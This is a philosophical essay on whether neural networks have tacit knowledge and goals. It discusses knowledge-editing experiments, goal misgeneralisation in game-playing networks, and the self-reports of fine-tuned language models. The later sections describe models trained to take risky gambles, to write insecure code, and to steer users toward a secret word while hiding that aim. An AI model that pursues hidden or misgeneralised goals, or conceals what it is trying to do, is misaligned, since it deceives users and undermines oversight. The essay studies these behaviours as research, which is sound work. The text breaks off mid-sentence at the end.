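The blog post *Tacit knowledge* (2020) describes a general difficulty in explaining how something can be both tacit and knowledge. If nobody can say what a person knows, it is unclear that she knows anything, but if somebody can say it, it is unclear why her knowledge counts as tacit. The difficulty is less serious for grammar, because a linguist can state a rule that the speaker can't. Malik's *Tacit Knowing* (2021) reports that Georg Hans Neuweg distinguishes this weak kind of tacit knowing from a strong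 kind that nobody could ever state. A goal in a neural network could be tacit in the weak sense if researchers could state it and the network could not.

Thornton (2022), in the handbook chapter *Tacit knowledge*, instead treats tacit knowledge as practical knowledge that is tied to particular situations but still structured by concepts. A joiner may be unable to describe how tight a joint should be, but she can make one and say "like this". This account seems right for a craft but doesn't help much with grammar, because demonstrating where "wanna" is allowed doesn't show that a speaker has the concept of a gap in a sentence.

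Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, accepts that hidden states of this kind help produce our beliefs, but denies that they are beliefs themselves. He calls them *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. One of his examples comes from Béla Julesz's vision experiments. Julesz showed each of a person's eyes a copy of the same random pattern of dots, with a patch shifted sideways in one copy. The person saw the patch in front of the other dots or behind them. Something in her visual system must have registered the difference between the two images, but she had no opinion about it and just believed that some dots looked nearer than others.

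According to Stich, people can normally report their beliefs, but they cannot report their subdoxastic states. He admits that this is not the whole difference. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, and most of them couldn't say what had changed. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. Stich still doesn't think they already believed that the pupils were larger, because the state that registered the pupils was cut off from the rest of their reasoning.

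Beliefs, by contrast, are what Stich calls "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Imagine a linguist who denies that English has a rule about gaps but accepts that her own theory would be false if it had one. Her speech follows the rule like everybody else's. If she believed in the rule, she would conclude that her theory was false, but whatever state keeps her from saying "wanna" where the rule forbids it never leads her to that conclusion.

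Evans similarly did not think that speakers literally believe the axioms, because he thought that beliefs serve many projects, whereas the states behind our grasp of grammar serve only one. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous can avoid it, warn his children, feed it to an enemy or take tiny doses to build up resistance. A rat that has become sick from the same food might only avoid it.

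This objection is weaker against tacit goals than against tacit beliefs. A goal affects behaviour by combining with information about how to reach it, and a state that always produced the same movement would hardly be a goal. A goal must therefore have some of the connections that Stich and Evans find missing in tacit knowledge of grammar, even if only within a single activity. For example, a chess program might have a state that makes it look for checkmate in every kind of position but would not lead it to seek a win by means outside the game, such as bribing its opponent.

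Thomas Nagel objects to calling such states knowledge, or at least the ones that Chomsky attributes to children. Malik reports that, for Nagel, a person knows a rule only if she could in principle recognise it when someone presents it to her. The principles that Chomsky thinks children are born with are too abstract for that. Nagel cautiously compares learning a language with digestion, which we do reliably without knowing how. The shared-cause test does not by itself rule out tacit knowledge of digestion. A single enzyme may be a common cause of our digesting many foods, but nobody would say that we tacitly know its chemistry. Davies avoids this problem by also requiring that a system's inputs and outputs represent something, as sentences do and food does not.

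John Searle doubts that such cases involve any representation. In *Intentionality* (1983), he discusses a beginner who learns to ski by following instructions such as "put your weight on the downhill ski", and who a few years later skis well without thinking about them. Searle thinks that she no longer follows the instructions, even unconsciously, because practice has given her body a capacity that makes them unnecessary. He calls such capacities the *Background*. They let us have beliefs and intentions and act on them, but they do not themselves represent anything. *On tacit knowledge for philosophy of education* defends the related view that we can be aware of the capacities behind skilled action, although at their core they do not have the structure of statements.

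Searle's main argument is a regress. To follow an instruction, you have to know how to apply it. If that knowledge consisted in having further instructions, you would have to know how to apply those, and so on without end. At some point you must be able to act without further instructions. The argument shows that using representations depends on abilities that aren't themselves representations, but it doesn't show which abilities these are. It therefore can't establish that grammar, or a goal that training has put into a network, belongs to the Background.

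The shared-cause test doesn't settle this either, because Searle could accept that the skier's trained balance may be a common cause of a hundred different turns and still deny that it represents anything. We have a better reason to think that a state represents something if changing its content would change the behaviour to match. If we altered the state connected with "a" so that it linked the name to James instead of John, the speaker would take all ten sentences to be about James. This is hard to explain unless the state carries information about whom "a" refers to.

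### Tacit means and visible targets

The philosopher Michael Polanyi did more than anyone else to make tacit knowing a subject of its own. Malik quotes his claim that "we can know things, and important things, that we cannot tell." In one of his examples, a person hammering in a nail uses the feeling of the handle against her palm to guide the blow, but her attention is on the nail. A pianist who starts attending to her fingers instead of the music may stumble. Polanyi concluded that in tacit knowing we attend *from* one thing, which is tacit, *to* another, which is in focus.

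On this picture, tacit knowledge of a goal looks odd, because the goal is to hit the nail, and the nail is the one thing in the example that the person is fully aware of. She can't describe how she hits it. Most skills are like this. Violinists and tennis players know quite well what they are trying to do, but would find it much harder to say how they do it.

Polanyi did allow for one exception. Malik describes his idea of a "tacit foreknowledge of yet undiscovered things", which guides a scientist who senses that she is getting closer to a solution she can't yet state. Trying to remember a name is a more everyday example. You can't say what the name is, but something about it guides your search, so you reject "Martin" and "Morris" and feel that "Marcus" is close. You still know that you are looking for a name. In these cases, people have tacit knowledge of the details of a goal, but they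 know explicitly that they are after something. A network that tacitly knew its goal without any explicit knowledge of it would be stranger than any of Polanyi's cases.

Malik adds that tacit knowledge has to show itself in what someone does. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates questions a slave who has never studied geometry until the slave solves a geometrical problem. Polanyi takes this to show that the slave had hidden knowledge all along, but Malik disagrees, because nothing the slave did before the questioning gave any sign of it. So a network with a state that stood for winning, but had no influence on its moves, would have no tacit knowledge of winning as its goal.

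Thalmann (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis from the University of Vienna, grants that a trained network can have a thin kind of know-how but denies that it has tacit knowing in Polanyi's full sense. He argues that the network combines its inputs in a certain way because of mathematical optimisation and doesn't mean anything by it, and that it has no body through which to become familiar with its tools. He also makes the important point that "opacity alone is not tacitness." When engineers can't tell from the weights what a network will do, that is a fact about the engineers, not a reason to say that the network knows something it can't express. His other arguments depend on accepting all of Polanyi's account, which concerns what people attend to. It is unclear whether anything in a network corresponds to attention in that sense, even though engineers use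 the word for one of its parts.

### A hundred squares and one charger

Evans and Davies wrote about rules and meanings, so adapting their test to goals goes beyond anything they claimed. The simplest adaptation replaces the 100 sentences with 100 situations.

Suppose a warehouse floor is a grid of squares with ten columns, numbered from west to east, and ten rows, numbered from south to north. A robotic trolley has to return to its charger in column 7, row 4. From any square, it moves east or west to column 7, then north or south to row 4, where it stops. Its behaviour fits the goal of reaching the charger from all 100 starting squares.

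An engineer could build the trolley with a lookup table of 100 entries, each pairing a square with a step. Or the engineer could store the two numbers 7 and 4 and give the trolley a procedure that compares them with its present position. Someone watching the trolley could not tell which design the engineer had used. But only the second design has a single stored state that helps to produce all 100 responses.

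We can see the difference by intervening. If we change the stored numbers to 2 and 9, the trolley heads for column 2, row 9 from wherever it is. Its step changes in 60 squares. It stays the same in the other 40, which are the squares in column 1, where the old and new destinations both lie to the east, and in columns 8, 9 and 10, where both lie to the west. If we instead change one entry in the table, the trolley's step changes in only one square. We would have to rewrite 60 entries to send it to the new destination.

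The 40 unchanged squares are as informative as the 60 changed ones. Cutting the trolley's power cable would also affect its behaviour everywhere, but nobody would conclude that the cable stood for the charger. If a state stands for the target, altering it should change the trolley's step only where the new target requires a different step, and the new step should be the right one for that target.

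A network might use neither design. The whole table can be compressed into five habits:

| Where the trolley is | What it does | Squares covered |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 1 to 6 | Moves east | 60 |
| Columns 8 to 10 | Moves west | 30 |
| Column 7, rows 1 to 3 | Moves north | 3 |
| Column 7, rows 5 to 10 | Moves south | 6 |
| Column 7, row 4 | Stops | 1 |

Each of the first four habits is a common cause of several responses, so the trolley might pass Davies's test for the rule "in columns 1 to 6, move east". But no single habit stands for the charger. If we reversed the habit for columns 1 to 6, the trolley would run into the west wall instead of finding a new destination. So a tacit goal requires a state that we could change to stand for another result, and the change must redirect the behaviour towards that result. A common cause of many responses isn't enough. Researchers have altered candidates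 for such a state inside game-playing networks, where the question is whether they found a state that stands for a target or only a habit that causes many responses.

A state can carry information about a place without making that place a goal. Suppose the trolley has a map that shows the charger and the loading bay, and a separate setting that determines which of them it heads for. Changing the charger's position on the map changes what the trolley does when it is heading for the charger. But the trolley still has this information when the setting sends it to the loading bay, and reaching the charger is then not its goal. An experimenter who redirects a network by changing an internal state therefore has to find out whether she has changed its goal or its information about how things are.

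A thermostat passes the adapted test. If you turn the dial from 18 degrees to 21, the thermostat behaves differently when the room is between 18 and 21 degrees, and the same as before outside that range. Anyone who denies that a thermostat knows its setting must require more of tacit knowledge than guidance by a single state. The best candidate is the kind of connection with other information that Stich and Evans look for in beliefs. A thermostat's setting can only turn the heating on or off. A trolley that found its way around a fallen pallet would be using its target more flexibly, and a system that could also ask someone to move the pallet would be more flexible still. This scale seems to have no natural point at which guidance becomes knowledge.

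### What language models store about the Eiffel Tower

Davies did not think that neural networks could pass his test, because it required inputs with similar meanings to share some property that triggers the common cause. In the networks of the 1980s, a word corresponded to a pattern of activity spread over many units, and the pattern varied with the context. "Coffee" in "drinking coffee" might have a different pattern from "coffee" in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns shared no property, nothing would make the network treat them alike.

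*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes Paul Smolensky's related view. He held that the rules of a grammar describe an idealised part of what a network does, but that the network does not do it by knowing the rules, explicitly or tacitly. In Quine's terms, the rules fit the network but do not guide it.

Budding argues that large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are different. The first layer converts each word into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*, and words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. She proposes weakening Davies's requirement so that inputs that belong together need not share an identical property, as long as their embeddings are close enough for the network to process them similarly.

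For single words, this may concede more to Davies than necessary. Most language models first represent "coffee" with the same list of numbers wherever it occurs, and context changes that representation only in later layers. The weaker requirement matters more for paraphrases such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built", which share only some of their words. But similar representations are weak evidence that a model treats two expressions as equivalent. "Hot" and "cold" have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, though a model should not treat them as equivalent. Most of the support for Budding's conclusion therefore has to come from experiments on what happens inside the model.

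She relies on experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted to find out where a language model stores facts, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They disrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers of the network. They then changed the weights in one of these layers so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome".

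After the change, the model usually gave the new answer to paraphrases as well, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had merely memorised separate sentences, we would expect the change to affect only one of them. Budding describes another edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, after which the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. She takes these results as preliminary evidence that the altered part of the network is a common cause of the model's various responses about the tower. The model would then have tacit knowledge, in Davies's sense, of where the tower is.

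Budding gives several reasons for caution. Some edits failed to carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. The same units often contribute to many different responses, so the common causes may not be cleanly separate. The evidence also comes from GPT-J, an early language model, although she thinks it reasonable to expect the same of later ones. Her most serious worry is that when Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiments in a 2023 study, edits to other layers worked about as well as those to the layers where the first step had located the fact.

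Budding concludes from the result of Hase and colleagues that the method may not reliably find the common cause. The result also suggests a stronger objection, that a successful edit may not show there was a common cause to find. Suppose the original model had stored a separate answer for every way of asking about the Eiffel Tower. An engineer might still be able to add something to a middle layer that responded to any mention of the tower and overrode all those answers with "Rome". The edit would carry over to paraphrases, even though the unedited model had only a list of answers. To establish a common cause, it would help to show that weakening one part of the original network removes the right answer from all the paraphrases together without affecting other facts.

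Budding also means less by "knowledge" than the word might suggest. She sets aside whether a model with tacit knowledge has beliefs or concepts, and is mainly interested in what explains its behaviour. Cursor's 2025 article *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?* reports that she accepts tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge. This makes her position easier to defend against Stich, who never denied that subdoxastic states carry information or influence what people do.

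Even if she is right about facts, her evidence doesn't concern goals. When researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they change something like the trolley's map. The edited model may give a tourist different directions, but it doesn't aim to get her to the tower, before or after the edit, unless something else in the network or in its instructions supplies that aim.

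## Game-playing networks that pursue the wrong target

Looking for a goal inside a network is easier when its behaviour leads to a visible place, as in a simple video game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained a network to play CoinRun, in which a small figure runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. The figure always starts at the left. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Touching it ended the level and earned a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The network's only input was the picture on the screen. After training for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, it reached the coin reliably.

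Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places within the figure's reach. The network still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where a network keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. A network that ran straight into the first monster would have a different problem, because it would have lost its skills as well.

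*CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that its trained network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. A script that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. A character that keeps moving right often runs into the coin by accident, and the network's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the network's character reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind the character. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their network with a hypothetical player that could not see the coin. Their network missed the coin less often than such a player would, so the coin may have influenced its behaviour.

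### The coin, the wall or just going right

Only the coin brought any reward, but it is unclear whether the network was trying to get it. A person who wanted the coin and mistakenly believed that coins are always at the right-hand end would still stop on seeing one halfway along, so that mistake alone doesn't seem to explain why the network kept going. Langosco and colleagues mention the possibility that the network could not recognise a coin with no wall beside it. If so, it could still have been after the coin, but only in the sense that it was after something it could recognise in one place.

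Another answer is that it was trying to reach the wall. The network's *actor* output chooses the moves, and its *critic* output estimates the reward still to come and helps train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest when the figure stood just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. To test whether the actor was also trying to reach the wall, the researchers made the wall at the end permeable. If it was, the figure should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. The figure reached the permeable wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

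This is good evidence against the wall as the target, at least for the actor, and only the actor moves the figure. "Go right" fits the behaviour best, but it could be a goal or merely a habit, like the trolley's habit of moving east whenever it is in columns 1 to 6. The script in the replication also goes right, and nobody would say that it represents the end of the level. The trained network is far more skilful than the script, but being good at jumping over things doesn't show that it represents a destination either.

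To tell a goal from a mere pattern of reactions, Langosco and colleagues use a formal method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues published in 2018. They take the path that a system has followed, τ, and ask how probable it would be if the system were pursuing some reward R:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

The sum runs over all the rewards we are considering, and η(R) is the probability we gave each one before seeing the path. They calculate p_device(τ) in the same way, but with fixed rules for reacting to what is directly ahead instead of rewards. The path counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route.

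The measure distinguishes pursuing the wrong goal from losing the ability to pursue any, but it uses only behaviour. The trolley with five habits takes a shortest path to the charger from every square, so it would count as an agent by this measure, although nothing inside it represents the charger. The CoinRun network would pass the test for tacit goals only if changing one of its internal states could make it head somewhere else. Langosco and colleagues did not alter its internal states, so their experiment shows which target the network's behaviour fits, but not whether that target guides it.

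### The cheese in the maze

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these networks much more closely. It had only ever found cheese in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

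In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, the fork, the network reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy. One was the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Another was the straight-line distance between them, which seemed to matter in addition to the number of steps. This is odd, because a network that simply looked for short routes should not be affected by whether the cheese was close by on the other side of a wall.

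The researchers then examined the network's activations. About halfway through its calculation, the network has 128 grids of them, called *channels*, each with 16 rows and 16 columns. Each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. By moving the cheese and looking at the grids, they found eleven channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

A channel that is active at the cheese's location might have no influence on where the network goes. To test this, the researchers ran the network on one maze while replacing the activations in the eleven channels with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they record the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect the network, while activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, even if the walls differ. Across 200 mazes, the replacement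 changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

The 40 per cent is low partly because cheese in a new place will often call for the same turn at the fork, just as the trolley often took the same step after its target moved. The 11 per cent is a bigger problem, because it should be close to zero. In a further check over 30 mazes, replacing the channels changed the probabilities of the network's moves by 1.26 per cent on average with the cheese in a random place and by 0.88 per cent with it in the same place. For eleven other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. So the position of the cheese makes a difference only in the channels being tested, but those channels seem to carry something else as well.

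In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed only one of the 32,768 activations in a layer of the network. They chose a square and set the activation at the corresponding position in channel 55 to 5.5. The network often walked to that square and ignored the cheese, but the edit worked less well for squares far from the path between the starting point and the top-right corner.

To measure this, the researchers averaged the probability of each correct step along the route to the chosen square, using the geometric mean. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These figures are averages per step, not success rates for whole routes. If every step of a ten-step route had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole route without deviating only 1.3 per cent of the time, although it might still arrive after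 a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

If we change a state so that it stands for a different square, the network tends to go to that square. This is much better evidence that the network passes the test than anyone has for CoinRun. But the trolley with a map showed that redirecting a system doesn't always change its goal, and the cheese channels look more like a map. When the researchers computed the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the activations and subtracted it, the network often behaved exactly as if they had hidden the cheese. The network also sometimes ignores an edited activation, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese far from the corner, so the channels can mark a square without the network going there.

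To change the goal, an experimenter would have to leave the map alone and change how the network uses it. The closest the study comes is a second edit, which made the network more likely to head for the top-right corner even though the cheese was still in the maze. Mini and colleagues suspect that this edit raises the priority of the corner. But they made it by comparing a maze that has an open path to the extreme top right with one that does not, so it might instead carry the information that such a path exists. Subtracting the edit had no effect on how often the network went to the corner, which is hard to explain if the edit only sets a priority. The maze network passes the test for a state that represents a place and guides its movements, but it is still unclear whether it also has a separate state that makes cheese its goal.

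### Plans for pushing boxes

A network that only had to walk towards a marked square could manage without thinking ahead, but this is much harder in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares on a small board. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well. "Model-free" means the engineers gave the network no built-in way of predicting what its moves would lead to, so if it plans, it learned to do so from reward alone.

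For each square of the board, Bush and colleagues tried to predict from the network's activations whether the player would later step onto the square, and from which side, and whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. They used *linear probes*, which are simple formulas fitted to make such predictions. The probes did far better than similar formulas that used only the picture of the board, so the network had computed a good deal about its own future moves. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

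The routes also changed in ways that suggest planning. In some levels the network first laid out an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the first was blocked. When the researchers forced the network to stand still for five steps, which gave it fifteen more rounds of calculation, the decoded routes predicted its later moves more accurately.

To test whether these plans caused the moves, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels with a short and a long way for the player to walk, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. Without intervention, the network chose the short way. The researchers then added the pattern for "never" to its activations at squares on the short way, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows how often the network then solved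 the level by the long way.

| Layer changed | Long walk, learned pattern | Long walk, random pattern | Long push, learned pattern | Long push, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied enormously between random patterns, so some random interference can also push the network off the short route. But the learned patterns worked much more often, and in every layer.

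Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) how a Sokoban network of this general kind builds its plans. The network stores future moves in particular channels. At every square, it applies small blocks of weights that encode how each move changes a position. These weights extend a route step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can grow instead.

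The interventions changed the network's route. Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the network still solved the level, so every success still ended with the boxes on the targets. They did not give the network a new goal, such as leaving a box in a corner, so strictly by the test, its goal is unproven. But I think the way it kept the old goal is also evidence. The researchers prompted only the start of the longer route, and the network worked out the rest and finished the puzzle. The goal of winning guided the reluctant chess player's moves in much the same way, since she changed her plan whenever her friend replied. If guidance by a goal is enough for trying in the permissive sense, the Sokoban network has a better claim to be trying than the other two networks.

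The network's goal also doesn't seem to be a stored target like the trolley's two numbers. The network can read the positions of the targets off the board, and training made it start building routes from them. That behavior may be built into the weights it applies everywhere on the board, in which case no single number represents "boxes belong on targets" and there is nothing simple to edit.

### A language model looking for a square

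Researchers have more recently studied similar questions in language models, which usually receive their goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move one step at a time to a goal square on a grid written out as text. They could decode from its activations where the model placed itself and the goal, usually to within two squares. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were the best ones available on the decoded map. More than half of its mistakes were good moves on that map, which suggests that the model was often wrong about the layout but still heading for the goal.

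Decoding a map is weaker evidence than the Sokoban interventions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) ranks evidence about networks on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which has association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Decoding a map shows only association. As *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) points out, a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. Arghal and colleagues did intervene, inserting activations from a grid with the goal or the player in another place, but the model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once and at certain words. Doing this at the words that describe the grid is much like showing the model another grid. The internal evidence therefore doesn't yet show that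 this model passes the test, although the instruction clearly affects what it does.

The same study contains a small sign that the model was drawn to something its instructions did not mention. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door and reach the goal, and it handled these perfectly. In others the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that it had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. It is hard to say whether this amounts to a goal or just a distraction, but it resembles the maze network's attraction to the top-right corner.

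### Whether learning from reward makes an agent

Even if a target guides these networks, someone might object that they can't try, because trying requires an agent and a network is only a mechanism. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning, which means training by reward, are agents, but that systems trained by supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer, are not.

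Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, which require a system to learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. Supervised and reinforcement learning systems both do this, so the criteria can't separate them. According to Butlin, the difference is that reinforcement learning is sensitive to the *instrumental value* of outputs, or what they make possible later. A network that learns to label photographs only learns to give a better answer to each one, because its label for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. When the CoinRun network jumps over an obstacle, the jump itself earns no reward, but training favours it because it puts the figure in a position to go on to the coin. The network learns to use the effects of its own outputs over a whole episode, which is a minimal version of doing one thing in order to achieve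 another.

An obvious objection is that this counts too many things as agents. A thermostat's outputs also change its later inputs, since it turns on the heating and the room gets warmer. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin even holds that our ability to choose for reasons consists of capacities "differing in complexity but not in kind" from those of thermostats. Kasirzadeh and McGeer quote this passage in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* in order to disagree with it.

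The reply is that the thermostat never learned to do this. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, follows Butlin in holding that behaviour that exploits such means counts towards agency only if the system learned it, because otherwise it lacks even minimal flexibility. Kasirzadeh and McGeer similarly say that glass is fragile without doing anything to become so, whereas abilities such as playing chess take practice, in which an agent acts, gets feedback and adjusts. They think reinforcement learning allows for such abilities.

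It is not obvious that a system's history should matter so much. An engineer could copy the Sokoban network's weights into a new machine, which would then play equally well without ever having practised. Kasirzadeh and McGeer consider a similar case, a physical duplicate of a skilled animal, and grant that it would have the same abilities. They answer that a living creature's abilities still depend on practice because they decay without it. But a trained network's weights don't decay when it isn't running, so this answer doesn't apply to the copy. Arguably, the copy inherits its status from the original, whose learning produced the weights. Requiring a history of learning also doesn't exclude all thermostats. A heating controller might learn by trial and error to switch on an hour before the family gets up, because this leads to reward later. By Butlin's criterion it would be a minimal agent,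 and I think his defenders should accept this. They can still deny that an ordinary dial thermostat is an agent, which was the claim that seemed absurd.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted in one way or another. A dial thermostat has no such model, and neither does the controller if it has merely learned when to switch on. The CoinRun network may also lack one. The Sokoban network is a stronger candidate, because its weights encode the effect of each move and it uses them to compare routes before taking one.

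Dung draws a related distinction between *habitual control*, in which a system has learned which actions tend to pay off in which situations, and *goal-directed control*, in which it represents the value of outcomes separately from the ways of reaching them. Butlin also claims that goal-directed systems act for reasons. Dung objects that this only redescribes goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons in the full sense may require the ability to reflect on one's reasons and approve or reject them. None of the game-playing networks has been shown to do that. But trying in the permissive sense doesn't obviously require it, since a bear that tries to eat a smartphone presumably doesn't reflect on its reasons.

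### Which of several targets it has

Even if Butlin is right that the CoinRun network is an agent, his argument doesn't establish which goal it pursues. In every training level the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were in the same place, so training rewarded pursuing any of the three equally. Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known difficulty in inferring people's goals from their behaviour, where two goals may lead to the same action in every observed situation. A critic could conclude that there is no fact about which goal the network has, and therefore that it has none.

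The conclusion is premature, because training is over and the network now has definite dispositions, including in situations it never met. The permeable wall made it possible to tell apart two targets that had coincided in training. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, but the network went for the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time.

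Small changes in training can also determine which target a network pursues. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network became much better at going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, found that training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere in the level. These results would be puzzling if statements about what such a network pursues were meaningless.

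Yet further tests don't always lead to a single answer. Langosco and colleagues also trained a network in a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the network collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The training never distinguished between pursuing keys and pursuing anything that looks like a key. The network's behaviour fits the second description better, but a few more tests might favour a third.

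Examining a network's internals can only partly identify its goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends distinguishing the form of a goal representation from its content, and the maze network shows why. We know in detail how channel 55 marks a square and roughly how the mark affects the network's movements, but this doesn't tell us whether the mark means "cheese", "reward" or "yellow thing over here". We could tell these meanings apart only by giving the network, for example, yellow objects that aren't cheese.

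I don't think this much indeterminacy rules out trying. We can truly say that a dog is trying to catch a rabbit without knowing whether any small animal that runs away would satisfy it just as well, and there may be no fact about that until the dog meets a different one, such as a ferret. A description of what an agent is trying to do can be accurate without being the only accurate one. We could ask a person which goal she had in mind, but we can't ask the CoinRun network because it produces only moves and estimates of reward.

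## Language models asked about the aims that training gave them

Researchers can compare what a language model does with what it says about its own aims. The model's report alone is poor evidence, because a chatbot that describes itself as helpful may only be repeating text from its training. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to behave in new ways without describing the behaviour to them.

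Researchers used *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment the examples were choices, such as one between a 50 per cent chance of a large reward and a guaranteed smaller one, and the model learned to take the gamble. The researchers then asked the model about its attitude to risk in a separate conversation that contained no gambles. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could say with significant accuracy whether training had made them seek or avoid risk.

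In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran three of Betley's experiments on smaller models. After fine-tuning on risky choices, one model gave the risk-seeking answer every time to questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Another learned to write code with security flaws, and about 82 per cent of its answers described its code as insecure.

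The third experiment trains a model to have something closer to a goal than a taste for risk. The model chats with someone and tries to get them to say a secret word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing what it is trying to do. After fine-tuning, Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model which word it wanted the user to say. Some questions offered a list of ten words, while others asked for a dictionary definition of the word or a film with the word in its title. The model's answers fitted its training 72 per cent of the time when the word was "ring" and 68 per cent when it was "spring".

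This looks like a goal that a model learned from examples and can now report, but practice at steering conversations towards rings may also incline a model to say "ring" whatever the question. Asking the same model which word it wants the user to avoid, or which word another player is after, would help to separate the two explanations. If it still said "ring", its answers would be evidence that training had made that word prominent, not that the model knew what it was aiming at.

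The same doubt applies to another result from Bozoukov and colleagues, who replaced the fine-tuning with one fixed list of numbers added to the activations in a single layer. They chose the numbers to make the original model give the answers in the training examples, and the model then described itself much as the fine-tuned one had. So a single change can cause both the choices and the description of them, which is what we would expect if the model were reporting whatever guides it. But the added numbers might just represent the concept of risk, which could lead the model both to pick the gamble and to answer "risk" when asked to choose between "risk" and "safety".

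The numbers that worked for risk were almost unrelated to those that worked for insecure code, and each set produced few correct self-descriptions in the other experiment. Bozoukov and colleagues suspect that the models adopt a separate "persona" for each task and have no general awareness of themselves.

### Macbeth buys a condo

Plunkett and colleagues asked models for reports that are much harder to get right just by having a single word in mind. They invented 100 characters, each of whom repeatedly chooses between two things of the same kind. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a random number between −100 and 100 to represent how much it matters to the character. They call these numbers weights, but I will call them importance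 scores to avoid confusion with a network's weights.

A character takes whichever option has the higher total:

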